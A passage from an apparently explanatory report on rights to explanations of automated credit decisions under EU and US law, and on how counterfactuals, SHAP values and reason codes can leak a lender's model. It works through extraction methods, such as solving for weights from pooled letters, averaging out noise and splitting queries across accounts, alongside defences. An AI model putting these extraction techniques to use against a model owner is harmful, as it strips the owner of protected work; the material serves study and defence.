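An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought CK should receive far more: the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. A lender that followed this advice with the loan model would send all four of the model's numbers to every applicant who asked.

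The Court of Justice requires a company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company may not withhold an explanation because its model is complex.

The Court held that sending someone a complex formula is not enough, but it did not hold that a company may always keep the formula secret. For a model with only three features, the formula might even be the clearest explanation available.

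For credit profiling, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual. For the applicant at (1, 1, 0), the lender could write that it would have approved the loan with savings of 0.82. But that sentence omits income and debt, which the model also used, so a careful lender would also list the data it used.

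The person may also be entitled to the score. CK had apparently received a different result from the one that led to her being refused. The Court pointed out that the right of access covers the credit profile actually established, because data a company generates about someone are still that person's data. The Court did not specify how many decimal places of the score the company must disclose.

### Who decides whether a secret stays secret

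Under the same judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person receives. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, because a national law cannot fix the outcome of a case-by-case assessment in advance.

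The regulator may therefore see the full model while the applicant sees only a summary. The GDPR binds the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy. In court, how a secret is protected depends more on national procedure. Article 9 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive provides for restricted documents, closed hearings and redacted judgments, but its wording covers lawsuits about the misuse of a secret, not disputes about access to personal data.

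### The AI Act and its dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. A person can ask the deployer, the organisation that used the AI system, to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right applies when the deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. It covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those for credit assessment, except those for critical infrastructure.

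Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions that are not fully automated. It therefore adds most where a loan officer makes the final decision with a model's help. Elsewhere it may add little, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that this may limit its practical effect. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, separately entitles borrowers to an explanation from consumer lenders whenever the creditworthiness assessment involved automated processing of personal data.

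The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear, but on a plain reading people can already ask for these explanations. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Those sections contain most of the duties on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments did not change it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies.

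A lender has two arguments against that reading. The first is that the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk is itself in a postponed section, so arguably no system has that status yet. The second, stronger argument is that the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A private lender that put its model into service in 2026 and never redesigned it might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86, though this could depend on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

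The postponement also means that an applicant could have the right to ask about a high-risk system before anyone has to tell them it exists. Article 26(11), which requires deployers to inform people that such a system is involved in decisions about them, is in the postponed part of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists it as having a grace period. I would not build a compliance plan on this gap, because the GDPR duty applies to fully automated refusals anyway.

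The GDPR may change. According to EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, the European Commission has proposed turning Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* reported that a draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. Negotiations on the wider package continue, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the security firm usd AG, expects agreement on the unfinished parts in the first half of 2027. For now, the existing articles and the 2025 judgment apply.

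### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires reasons for a decision rather than an account of the logic behind it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

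The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to pick the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and name the factors with the largest shortfalls. For a linear model, this is the same as calculating SHAP values with all applicants as the background. Based on the SHAP values worked out earlier for (1, 1, 0), the lender would name savings and then debt.

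The lender doesn't have to include the numbers. The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. More than four reasons are unlikely to help, according to the commentary. A letter that names savings and debt gives an outsider a short ranking. Magara and colleagues found no systematic advantage from this kind of information in their tests.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that refuses credit partly because of a consumer report to disclose any credit score it used and the key factors behind that score. The score usually comes from a credit bureau rather than the lender's own model.

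The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty to give reasons applies to machine learning. In its view, a lender cannot use a model so complex that the lender cannot state specific and accurate reasons. The lender remains responsible even if another company supplies the model, as FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* notes. The Bureau withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, but the statute and Regulation B still require specific reasons.

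In a second circular, 2023-03, the Bureau warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on its sample form if that was not the real reason. A lender should check the circular's current status before citing it, but the duty to give accurate reasons doesn't depend on the circular.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, including those about lending, housing and employment. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A person can then ask how the technology processed their information to produce its output, and how the business used that output. The business may leave trade secrets out of its answer. Many loan decisions will fall outside these rules because California's privacy statute exempts personal information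 that federal financial privacy law covers.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, requires more detail. After an adverse decision, the deployer must state the principal reasons, how and to what degree the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. The deployer may withhold a trade secret but must tell the person it is doing so and give a basis for withholding it. The legislature postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026 amid continuing disputes about its content, so an owner needs to check the current text and date before relying on the 2024 version.

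These exceptions let a company make the initial decision about what to keep secret, whereas in the EU a company that invokes a trade secret must submit the information to an authority or court. A model owner with customers in both places therefore can't handle refusals the same way in both.

### What the duties mean for the response

For each duty, the table shows an answer that the applicant at (1, 1, 0) might receive. The answers in the last column are plausible, but no regulator has approved their wording.

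| Duty | What the person must learn | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The model used income, debt and savings, and savings of 0.82 would have led to approval |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The model recommended refusal and a loan officer agreed, mainly because of savings and debt |
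| Regulation B | The specific principal reasons | Savings and debt |
| California regulations | How the technology produced its output, and how the business used it | The GDPR answer, with a statement that the lender followed the model |
| Colorado law, 2024 text | The principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | Savings and debt, taken from the application form and scored by the model, which determined the result |

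None of these duties requires disclosing raw gradients or a full list of SHAP values, or providing a public interface that explains decisions on invented applicants. A lender may compute gradients or SHAP values to find the principal reasons, but it can keep them secret.

A model owner who withholds probabilities to protect it may still have to disclose an individual's score under the European right of access, or a credit score under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

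### One letter or many

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) made counterfactual explanations prominent in law with *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They argued that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a different one. A counterfactual can do all three without describing the inside of the model, so they expected it to conflict less with trade secrets than disclosing the algorithm would.

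The argument depends partly on the distance measure. Their preferred measure divides the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which reflects how much it varies between people, and adds up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change few features. If income, debt and savings vary equally, the applicant at (1, 1, 0) learns only that savings of 0.82 would have been enough. That keeps most of the lender's rule secret, but a counterfactual chosen by straight-line distance would not.

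Even the better measure offers little protection once people compare letters. Suppose three refused applicants do so:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Savings | Savings needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.77 |

Each letter gives one point on the decision boundary. If the rule has the form savings ≥ a + b · income + c · debt, the letters provide three equations:

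a + 0.4b + 0.6c = 0.82
a + 0.7b + 0.2c = 0.52
a + 0.1b + 0.3c = 0.77

The solution is approximately savings ≥ 0.653 − 0.333 · income + 0.5 · debt. The lender's constant is 0.65, and the other two coefficients are correct. The rounding errors in the three letters happen to be equal, so they affect only the constant. Usually all three numbers would be slightly off. Nobody invented an applicant or sent a query to copy the model.

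Copying a neural network would take far more letters, since the copies trained on counterfactuals needed hundreds of records. But a loan broker or a claims company may well see hundreds of letters from the same lender. In 2018, a public campaign in Germany, OpenSCHUFA, also encouraged people to request their records from the credit bureau and donate them, so that researchers could study how the bureau's scoring worked.

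The claim that a counterfactual keeps the model's inner workings secret is reasonable for one letter to one person, provided the lender chooses a suitable distance measure. It does not hold for a large collection of letters, and the model's owner has few legal means of preventing someone from assembling one. The GDPR lets a company refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests, but a single request from each of 500 rejected applicants is hardly excessive.

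The Commission's proposals could change this. EDRi reports that they would let companies refuse, delay or charge for access requests on grounds that include abuse. An opinion summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that a request should count as abusive only if the requester has abusive intent, not merely because its purpose is something other than data protection. The distinction would matter to a campaign like OpenSCHUFA, whose participants request their own data partly to study the scoring system.

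### Whether a copy made from lawful answers is theft

Trade-secret law may help the owner after someone has built a copy. Under Article 2(1) of the Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a lender's model could meet all three conditions.

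But the Directive protects a secret only against unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure. Article 3 permits people to observe, study or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they are under a valid legal duty not to acquire the secret that way. Working out a rule from letters that applicants received lawfully looks much like such study. A remote prediction service is less certain to count as a "product or object" under Article 3, because the customer never possesses the model. If it does not, an outsider could still rely on the article's broader permission for honest commercial practices, but a court would have more room to disagree.

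American federal law is similar. The Defend Trade Secrets Act excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret, so someone who bought a few predictions and used them to solve for the loan model's weights would have a good defence.

Collecting information on a large scale can weaken that defence. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a company let the public request life insurance quotes from its database, and the defendants hired someone whose software collected more than 43 million of them. A US appeals court held in 2020 that taking enough quotes could amount to taking the secret database, even though each quote was publicly available. It upheld a finding of misappropriation in the same dispute in 2024. The case concerned stored data, not a model. An owner could still make the same argument about an outsider who sends millions of automated requests, but much less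 easily about three applicants who compared their letters.

Terms of service give the owner a further claim, for breach of contract, against a customer who agrees not to reverse engineer the model or train a competing one and then does either. In the EU, a valid term of this kind can also take away the customer's permission under Article 3. American courts have not always given such terms that effect. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that breaking a licence term against reverse engineering did not by itself make the reverse engineering an improper means.

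A contract binds only those who agree to it. The lender can impose terms on a business that buys access to its interface, but a refused applicant has a statutory right to the explanation without signing anything. Someone who buys a copy of the model from a customer who broke the terms also has no contract with the lender. Under Article 4 of the Directive, that buyer is liable only if they knew, or should have known, that the seller had used or disclosed the secret unlawfully.

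The owner's choices also affect a trade secret claim. If a lender's interface returns exact gradients to every customer, any of them can recover its formula with one request, and a court may doubt that the formula was still secret or that the lender took reasonable steps to protect it. A dated test of how much more the explanations reveal about the model, with a record of what the lender changed as a result, would be useful evidence of reasonable steps.

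## Reducing what an explanation reveals

The law lets a model's owner withhold most of the numbers that the attacks use, so the obvious first defense is to return fewer of them. This takes little new software, and the owner can often predict the effect. Adding noise, rewriting the explanation and monitoring callers take more work, and an attacker who knows about them can often adapt.

### Returning less

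A lender that sends only reason codes would tell the applicant at (1, 1, 0) "savings, then debt". Without numbers, an outsider can't rescale a gradient or subtract one set of SHAP values from another. Magara and colleagues found that rankings gave attackers no systematic advantage on tabular models, although EGSteal needs only a ranking to copy a graph network.

A caller who can choose the inputs can still get numbers out of a ranking by finding where the order changes. Suppose the lender lists first whichever feature lowers the applicant's score more, compared with an average applicant who has debt of 0.5 and savings of 0.5. With debt at 1, the order switches at savings of 0.25, because each then lowers the score by 1.5 points. With debt at 0.8, it switches at savings of 0.35. A fall of 0.2 in debt moves the switch by 0.1 in savings, so a unit of savings counts twice as much as a unit of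 debt. Finding both points takes about 20 requests. But the caller can recover the whole approval rule from labels alone in about 30, so the reason codes add little.

A short list reveals more if it includes the SHAP values. For a linear model with 50 features, two full lists reveal every weight. If the service returns only the top three values, an outsider needs about 34 requests, each moving three features far enough from their averages to get them onto the list. That is still fewer than the 51 requests needed if the service returns only scores. Applicants lose little from a short list, with or without the values, because few people can use more than four reasons.

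Rounding must leave the counterfactual on the accepted side of the boundary. The applicant at (1, 1, 0) needs savings of 0.817, so a lender that rounds this to 0.8 gives advice that leads to another refusal. Rounding up to 0.9 is safe, but the applicant then saves more than necessary. The outsider still learns that the threshold lies between 0.8 and 0.9, and can find it to within a thousandth with seven label queries instead of ten, so rounding removes most of the counterfactual's advantage. Rounding works less well when the service minimises straight-line distance, because an outsider can submit an applicant far from the boundary, and rounding hardly changes the direction of a long move.

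Returning one counterfactual instead of several removes the extra fidelity that Aïvodji and colleagues measured with three, five and seven. It also leaves the applicant with no alternative if the suggested change is impossible. Oksuz and colleagues suggest that owners may have to limit the number, variety or precision of counterfactuals, and acknowledge that this conflicts with the purpose of providing them. The service should also return the same counterfactual each time the same applicant asks, or an outsider can collect the full set by repeating the request. Returning only one doesn't affect the attacks on linear models and trees, which need just one counterfactual per request.

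A service that explains only refusals blocks DualCF in its original form, but not Counterfactual Clamping. It also weakens the Tree Reconstruction Attack, because the outsider can still prove that a region contains only refusals, but not that a region contains only approvals. The drawback is that approved applicants don't find out how close they came to a refusal.

### What differential privacy protects

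Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as training a model, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. For every set of possible results S, the procedure must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A common way to achieve this is to limit each record's influence on every training step and then add random noise to the step.

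The guarantee does not keep the model secret. Suppose the noise changes the lender's weight for savings from 6 to 5.8. The lender then uses 5.8 for every decision, and an outsider who receives the gradient recovers 5.8 and has an exact copy of the model in use. The guarantee still holds, as it would even if the lender published all the weights.

Patel, Shokri and Zick showed in 2022 that explanations computed from a model trained with differential privacy can't weaken the protection of its training records. But Oksuz and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't automatically cover other records used to compute the explanation, such as SHAP's background data. It also doesn't protect the person whose application the service is explaining.

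### Private counterfactuals

Noise can still make copying harder in practice. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) added noise while training the network that generates the counterfactuals. The outsider submitted up to 1,000 random inputs to target neural networks with 16 hidden layers, and trained a smaller network to imitate each target's probabilities.

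On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 150,000 borrowers, ordinary counterfactuals gave a fidelity of 83–87% with 50 to 200 requests, and private ones gave 60–75%. The table shows the range of fidelity between 50 and 1,000 requests, along with two measures of the explanations. "Gain" is the average rise in the probability of the desired class, and "change" is the total amount by which the features moved.

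| Dataset | Fidelity, no counterfactuals | Fidelity, private counterfactuals | Gain, ordinary and private | Change, ordinary and private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 57–79% | 60–83% | 0.243, 0.121 | 24.6, 17.0 |
| Credit card fraud | 60–81% | 63–82% | 0.700, 0.445 | 35.3, 10.5 |
| California Housing | 59–75% | 59–68% | 0.633, 0.678 | 3.9, 1.0 |

With private counterfactuals, the copy's fidelity was close to what the outsider could achieve without any counterfactuals. On Housing, using them lowered fidelity from 75% to 68%, so an outsider would ignore them.

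Smaller changes normally benefit the recipient, but on the two financial datasets the gain also fell, which suggests that many private counterfactuals stop short of the boundary. An applicant whose approval probability rises by 0.121, from 0.30 to 0.42, is still refused. The paper doesn't report what applicants would care about most, which is how many of the private counterfactuals change the decision.

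The experiment may also overstate the protection against an outsider who already has real loan applications. The outsider in the experiment had only random inputs, and the ordinary generator supplied the missing data by turning them into realistic records. On Give Me Some Credit, an error score that is lower for realistic records fell from 15.6 for the random inputs to 8.6 for ordinary counterfactuals, but was 15.7 for private ones.

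*On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, a 2025 follow-up by Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, compared noise added to the explainer with noise added while training the target model. They used the Housing data and EEG recordings labelled by whether the person's eyes were open, with noise levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

Without noise, fidelity on Housing rose from 70% with 50 requests to 80% with 1,000. The highest noise level in the explainer reduced fidelity to 50–72%. It also cut the gain from 0.488 to 0.055, so the average counterfactual hardly moved the applicant towards approval. In the 2024 study, an outsider with no counterfactuals reached 75% on the same dataset. At the highest noise level, the explanations seem to give the outsider about as little help as they give the applicant.

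Noise in the target's training affects everyone who receives a decision, even those who never ask for an explanation. A noise level of 0.5 lowered the highest fidelity on Housing to 75%, or to about 71% when the explainer was noisy too. On EEG, the highest noise level reduced the target's accuracy from 94% to 85% and its recall, the share of positive cases it caught, from 90% to 66%. A lender would be unlikely to accept so many extra errors to keep its model secret.

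### Noise in each response

A simpler option is to alter each explanation just before returning it. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Yan and co-authors tested this against DMEAE, their own attack on image classifiers, by slightly changing the explanations with a method normally used to create misleading inputs. The accuracy of the copied models changed by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

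Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much the explanations had contributed to the copy's accuracy. If the explanations had raised it by one point, the defence would have removed about half of the benefit, but if they had raised it by ten, the defence would have removed almost none. Either way, the copy remained nearly as accurate, because the outsider still had the predictions and most of the structure of each map. A change that a person can see may make little difference to a network trained on thousands of maps.

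An outsider can also average away fresh random noise by repeating the same query. Suppose the loan service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each SHAP value. For an applicant with no savings, whose true value is −3, one response is typically off by about 0.5. The average of 100 responses is typically off by about 0.05, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses.

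The lender could stop this by storing the noisy answer and returning it each time the same applicant asks. But the outsider can submit 100 applicants who differ only in income. In the loan model, income doesn't affect the SHAP value of savings, so each response is a new measurement of the same number. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a similar attack that averages noisy predictions for several altered versions of an input. Oksuz and colleagues warn that outsiders can combine noisy explanations too, and that researchers often test defences only against a fixed attack.

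An outsider can't average out noise from the counterfactual generator's training by repeating a query, because the finished generator makes the same error every time. But the outsider can use label queries to check the generator's counterfactuals and correct them.

Success against a different attack is not evidence that noise prevents copying. DeepLeak, a 2026 study of image classifiers, used clipping, masking and noise to reduce membership leakage by 46.5–95%, while usefulness fell by at most 3.3% on average, but it didn't test model extraction. The MemGuard defence hides membership by altering the model's scores but leaves the explanations unchanged. Attacks that used the explanations still separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.872–0.885, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

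### Rules that are true but narrow

Faithful Defense, introduced in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025), keeps every explanation correct but makes it apply to as few other people as possible. It is designed for models made of rules, such as decision trees, so a lender with a neural network would have to change models to use it.

The earlier tree refuses anyone with savings of up to 0.4 or debt above 0.7. Suppose the form also asks for income, which the tree ignores. An applicant with income 0.2, debt 0.5 and savings 0.2 could receive the tree's own rule: "We refuse applicants with savings up to 0.4." If applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on each feature, an outsider who sees this rule knows the decision for 40% of them. The lender could instead write: "We refuse applicants with savings up to 0.4, debt up to 0.6 and income up to 0.3."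 This is also true, but it covers only 7.2% of applicants.

The method starts with a rule that the applicant meets, then adds other conditions that are also true of the applicant, up to a set number. It chooses the conditions that leave the fewest training records covered by the rule. Finding the best set can be slow, so a quicker version adds one condition at a time, always the one that excludes the most remaining records. This version is guaranteed to exclude at least 63% as many records as the best set would, and usually takes less than a tenth of a second. If an explanation already given also fits a new applicant, the service reuses it and reveals nothing further.

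Zhong and her co-authors tested the method on three credit datasets with up to 2,000 requests. The outsider knew how each feature was distributed and chose queries by sampling at random outside the regions already explained, picking the most informative inputs, or moving one feature just past the edge of an explanation. The outsider also built the explanations into the copy, so that it refused anyone who matched one of them.

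On the two larger datasets, FICO and German credit, the copies usually made more errors than when the service returned the original rule or added conditions at random. In some tests they did about as badly as copies built without explanations. The benefit was less clear on the smallest dataset, which has 480 loans.

LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better than Faithful Defense after the first 1,000 requests, but only because its explanations were less accurate. If applied as rules, those explanations would have refused 19.78% of the FICO test applicants whom the model accepted, compared with none for Faithful Defense.

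The recipient gets a correct rule but can't tell which part of it matters. In the example, the applicant might work to raise their income above 0.3, which would not change the decision. Zhong and colleagues say the method isn't meant to show people how to get a different decision, because such advice would reveal which features the model uses.

The added conditions may also cause legal trouble, because the letter names debt and income though neither caused the refusal. The paper argues that the lender could split its rule into an equivalent set of narrower rules that mention debt and income. A regulator who expects the specific principal reasons may not accept this argument.

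An outsider who knows about the defence can also try to remove the padding. Raising debt to 0.65 in the example takes the applicant outside the stated rule, but the lender still refuses, which suggests that the limit on debt was unnecessary. The third query strategy makes changes of this kind, but the outsider in the tests didn't use the answers to shorten the rules built into the copy. A test in which the outsider did so would be more demanding.

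### Watermarks in counterfactuals

A watermark doesn't stop anyone from building a copy, but it may help the owner prove where the copy came from. CFMark, which Guo, Choudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced, moves each counterfactual c by a small amount θ before the service returns it. To choose θ, the owner trains a simulated copy f̂ on the altered counterfactuals and looks for changes that increase

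ln(f̂(c + θ) / f̂(c))

This makes the copy more confident about the marked counterfactual than the unmarked one. One penalty keeps the target's output nearly the same for both, and another discourages marks that would have the same effect on a model trained without them.

To check a suspect model, the owner submits many pairs of marked and unmarked counterfactuals and compares the probabilities the model returns. If the marked versions receive higher probabilities on average, by more than a chosen margin and more than chance would explain, the owner concludes that the model learned from marked counterfactuals. The test needs probabilities, so it doesn't work on a service that returns only decisions, or on a copy that a competitor keeps for internal use and outsiders can't query.

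Guo and colleagues tested CFMark on 1,800 models, using four datasets and three methods of generating counterfactuals, and report an average F1 score of about 0.89. F1 combines the share of flagged models that were trained on marked counterfactuals with the share of models trained on them that the test flagged. Two thirds of the models had been trained that way, so a test that flagged every model would score 0.80. With counterfactuals from the C-CHVAE method, CFMark also averaged 0.80, and its score fell to 0.52 on the Credit dataset. With the DiCE method, it scored 0.93 to 0.98.

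The models that were supposed to pass the check were copies made from predictions alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often CFMark would wrongly flag a model that a competitor had trained honestly on their own data. The risk is real, because without the second penalty, the test wrongly flagged 48 of 50 prediction-only copies in one setting. With the penalty at full strength, it flagged none.

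The mark makes very little difference to most recipients. On average, the share of counterfactuals that changed the decision fell by 1.3%, and their distance from the applicant grew by 1.6%. The worst case was HELOC with C-CHVAE, where that share fell from 100% to 94%.

CFMark survived two common ways of removing a watermark. Further training hardly affected detection, and the owner still detected more than 75% of copies after the outsider had removed about 60% of the network's connections. But neither method was designed to defeat CFMark. An outsider could use label queries to move each counterfactual back to the boundary, which would discard much of the mark before training. A functionally equivalent copy would probably escape detection too, because it would treat marked and unmarked counterfactuals almost identically, as the target does.

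A watermark can also lose most of its effectiveness once someone designs an attack to remove it. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) describes an attack that reduced the success rate of existing watermarks by at least 88.79%. The paper's own watermark kept a success rate of at least 70.15% in copies after the same attack. These tests used watermarks in ordinary predictions, so neither figure applies directly to counterfactuals.

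### Watching the callers

Query monitoring flags callers whose requests don't resemble ordinary use. PRADA, a detector from 2019, measures the distances between a caller's inputs, since artificial queries tend to be spaced differently from real ones. A service can also limit requests and check each caller's identity.

Monitoring should work best against attacks that send many artificial inputs, such as MEGEX, which needs millions of generated images. A binary search is also conspicuous because it repeatedly submits the same applicant with one number changed. The Tree Reconstruction Attack is conspicuous too because it queries the exact centres of boxes.

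Attacks that train a copy on counterfactuals are much harder to detect. Aïvodji and colleagues needed at most 1,000 requests, and their best-informed attacker submitted real records. A loan broker might send as many applications in an ordinary month, so any request limit low enough to stop the attacker would also stop the broker. No practical limit can stop someone who needs only one straight-line counterfactual to copy a linear model.

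An outsider can also spread requests across several accounts. If the service allows 100 requests per account, an outsider with ten accounts can send 1,000 and combine the answers, and no single account shows enough of the pattern to be flagged. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to open, but they don't prevent ten real customers from cooperating.

A detector that is right most of the time can still flag mostly honest callers. Suppose ten of 100,000 callers are copying the model, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 1,000 honest callers and at most ten who are copying the model. Many of the honest callers will be applicants trying different loan amounts to see what they can afford, and blocking them would defeat the purpose of the explanations.

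As a stricter check, the lender can explain only real applications from people whose identity and figures it has verified. This prevents outsiders from choosing their inputs, which most of the exact attacks require. Applicants can no longer explore other scenarios, though they can still pool the explanations they receive. Explanations already sent or stored need separate protection. Oksuz and colleagues recommend encryption, restricted access, limits on how long the model's owner keeps them, and a log of who has read them.

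### Measured effects

The fidelity figures below come from different experiments, so they don't rank the measures against one another.

| Measure | Attack in the test | Measured effect | Cost to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of features without values | AUTOLYCUS, with the SHAP ranking | Fidelity 0.16 points lower than with random features, within the margin of error | No indication of how much each feature mattered |
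| One counterfactual instead of several | Training on counterfactuals | Lower fidelity than with three, five or seven | No alternative if the change is impossible |
| Explanations of refusals only | Clamping, compared with DualCFX on a service that explains both decisions | 98% instead of 99% on Default Credit, 92% instead of 98% on HELOC | Approved applicants get no explanation |
| Noise in the counterfactual generator (2024) | Distillation, 50 to 200 requests | 60–75% instead of 83–87% on Give Me Some Credit | Gain towards the desired decision falls from 0.243 to 0.121 |
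| Highest noise level in the explainer (2025) | Distillation, 1,000 requests | 72% instead of 80% on Housing | Gain falls from 0.488 to 0.055 |
| Medium noise level in the target's training (2025) | Distillation, up to 1,000 requests | At most 75% instead of 80% on Housing | Less accurate decisions for everyone |
| Small changes to image explanations | DMEAE | Copy's accuracy changes by 0.49 to 0.65 points | A slightly altered map |
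| Faithful Defense | Three query strategies, 2,000 requests | Usually more errors in the copy on two of three datasets | Irrelevant conditions, and no advice on what to change |
| CFMark watermark | Training on counterfactuals, and DualCF | Detects copies with an F1 score of 0.52 to 1.00, but doesn't prevent them | 1.3% fewer counterfactuals work, on average |
| Query limits and monitoring | Indirect evidence only | Slows attacks that need many requests | Delays or blocks for honest callers |

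## Deciding which explanation each recipient gets

The protective measures described so far are meant to keep the model secret. A lender should first decide whether to keep it secret, because an explanation can't leak a formula that the lender has already published.

### The case for secrecy

A lender may spend years collecting repayment records and testing features, and end up with a list of weights that fits on one page. A competitor who copies the list avoids all of that work. Even Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and leading critic of secret models, acknowledges in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if people instead used an interpretable model, one whose calculations a person can follow. She sees policy as the only way around this.

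The other main argument is gaming, and the best direct evidence comes from a field experiment in Kenya. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) used an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what a model predicted about them. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the model predicted that they were high earners. The experiment varied how much participants knew about the model's decision rule, and full disclosure reduced the performance of standard rules by 23%.

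They also built rules that allow for gaming. Suppose a person's reward rises by β for each unit of a feature, and changing the feature by z costs them ½cz². Their best choice is z = β / c, so people game a feature most when it has a large weight and is easy to change. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports that participants sent about 25 more texts a week for each extra cent offered per text. A similar reward for missed incoming calls had no clear effect. The new rules account for the cost of changing each feature, and disclosure reduced their performance by only 9.3%. The standard errors are 5.9 points for the standard rules and 4.2 for the new ones, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

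The experiment offered cash rewards rather than loans, and phone habits are easier to change than a salary that an employer confirms. A refused applicant also learns less from one counterfactual than the participants did from the whole rule. But the counterfactual shows exactly what that applicant would need to change to game the next application.

The people who enter the data can game a model too. Colombia used a poverty score to decide who received subsidised health insurance, with a cutoff of 47 for urban families. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that after local officials learned the algorithm, an unusually large number of families scored just low enough to qualify. Household surveys that had no bearing on benefits showed no such excess. The excess was larger where mayoral elections were close, which suggests that politicians rather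 than applicants were manipulating the scores. A lender has the same problem if a car dealer fills in the loan form and earns a commission on each sale.

### When secrecy backfires

Applicants who can't see a rule will guess it, and their mistakes can hurt the lender. Suppose people with real savings of at least 0.4 repay their loans, and anyone can temporarily inflate their savings by up to 0.2 when they apply. A lender who expects this sets the threshold at 0.6. If the rule is public, everyone with real savings of at least 0.4 can reach 0.6 and nobody else can, so the lender makes no errors.

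Now suppose the lender hides the rule, and applicants conclude from their friends' results that the threshold is 0.59. They inflate their savings only to 0.59, so the lender refuses everyone whose real savings are between 0.4 and 0.6, all of whom would have repaid. If savings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the guessed rule differs from the real one for only 1% of people, but the lender wrongly refuses 20%.

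Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the difference in error between a hidden rule and a public one the "price of opacity". It is 20 percentage points here. They show that it can be large in practice, using data on loan requests, and that secrecy can do the most harm to applicants with few social connections. The price of opacity can also be negative, because applicants' wrong guesses sometimes cancel out the lender's errors. The result concerns lenders who have designed their rule to withstand gaming. A lender who hasn't may still do better with secrecy, at least until applicants work out the rule.

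### The case for openness

Rudin responds to the gaming argument by saying that a well-designed score should be hard for applicants to improve without becoming better borrowers. That is persuasive when applicants raise their scores by paying off debt, but not when they do so with savings borrowed from a relative. Her arguments about accuracy and errors are stronger.

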